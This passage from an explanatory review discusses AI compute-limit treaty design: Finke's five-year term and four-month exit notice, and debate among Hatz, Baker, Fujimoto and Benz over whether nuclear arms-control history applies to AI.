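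Safety tests can give false confidence too. In one that Finke describes, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had raised its cap after the first result would have acted too soon.

Finke therefore recommends a five-year treaty. A new organisation would spend that time proposing conditions for higher limits. If the governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the treaty by two years or let it end. The SALT negotiators missed a similar five-year deadline. AI companies might use the final months to prepare for a burst of training when the limits expired.

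Any country could leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice rather than the six required by the ABM Treaty and START I. Finke chose the shorter period mainly because a country outside the treaty might suddenly start to catch up, and the fastest-built major AI data centre so far took about four months. A short notice period might persuade cautious governments to sign, but it would also help a government that planned to leave, which could prepare its chips and buildings in advance and give its rivals only four months to respond.

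### Is the nuclear comparison useful?

Critics of the nuclear analogy doubt that any of this history applies to AI. According to Hatz, they point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also mostly software, private companies lead its development, and it changes quickly. Governments agree less widely on the danger of AI than they did on the danger of nuclear weapons after the bombing of Hiroshima.

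These differences are good reasons not to copy a nuclear treaty or institution, but the comparison still has some value. Many authors whom Hatz reviews think an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would struggle to monitor software. However, in an earlier study covered by the same review, Baker argues that inspectors could make the problem manageable by concentrating on chips, which, unlike software, are physical objects.

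Hatz defends narrower uses of nuclear history. Researchers can use its terms for describing rivalry, such as deterrence and stability, and take warnings from events such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. The history also shows that governments have seriously considered proposals as radical as international control of a technology.

This defence is reasonable but hard to test, because it counts as a lesson whether or not a nuclear policy would work for AI. Hatz also selected works that set out to learn from nuclear history, so the review was likely to include authors who thought they had learned something.

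Fujimoto and Benz defend the nuclear comparison on more practical grounds: both technologies could cause enormous harm, the superpowers left a long record of verified agreements, and AI researchers already know something about nuclear deterrence. That familiarity can also mislead, since someone used to thinking about missiles may expect a limit on chips to restrain an army as directly as a limit on launchers did.
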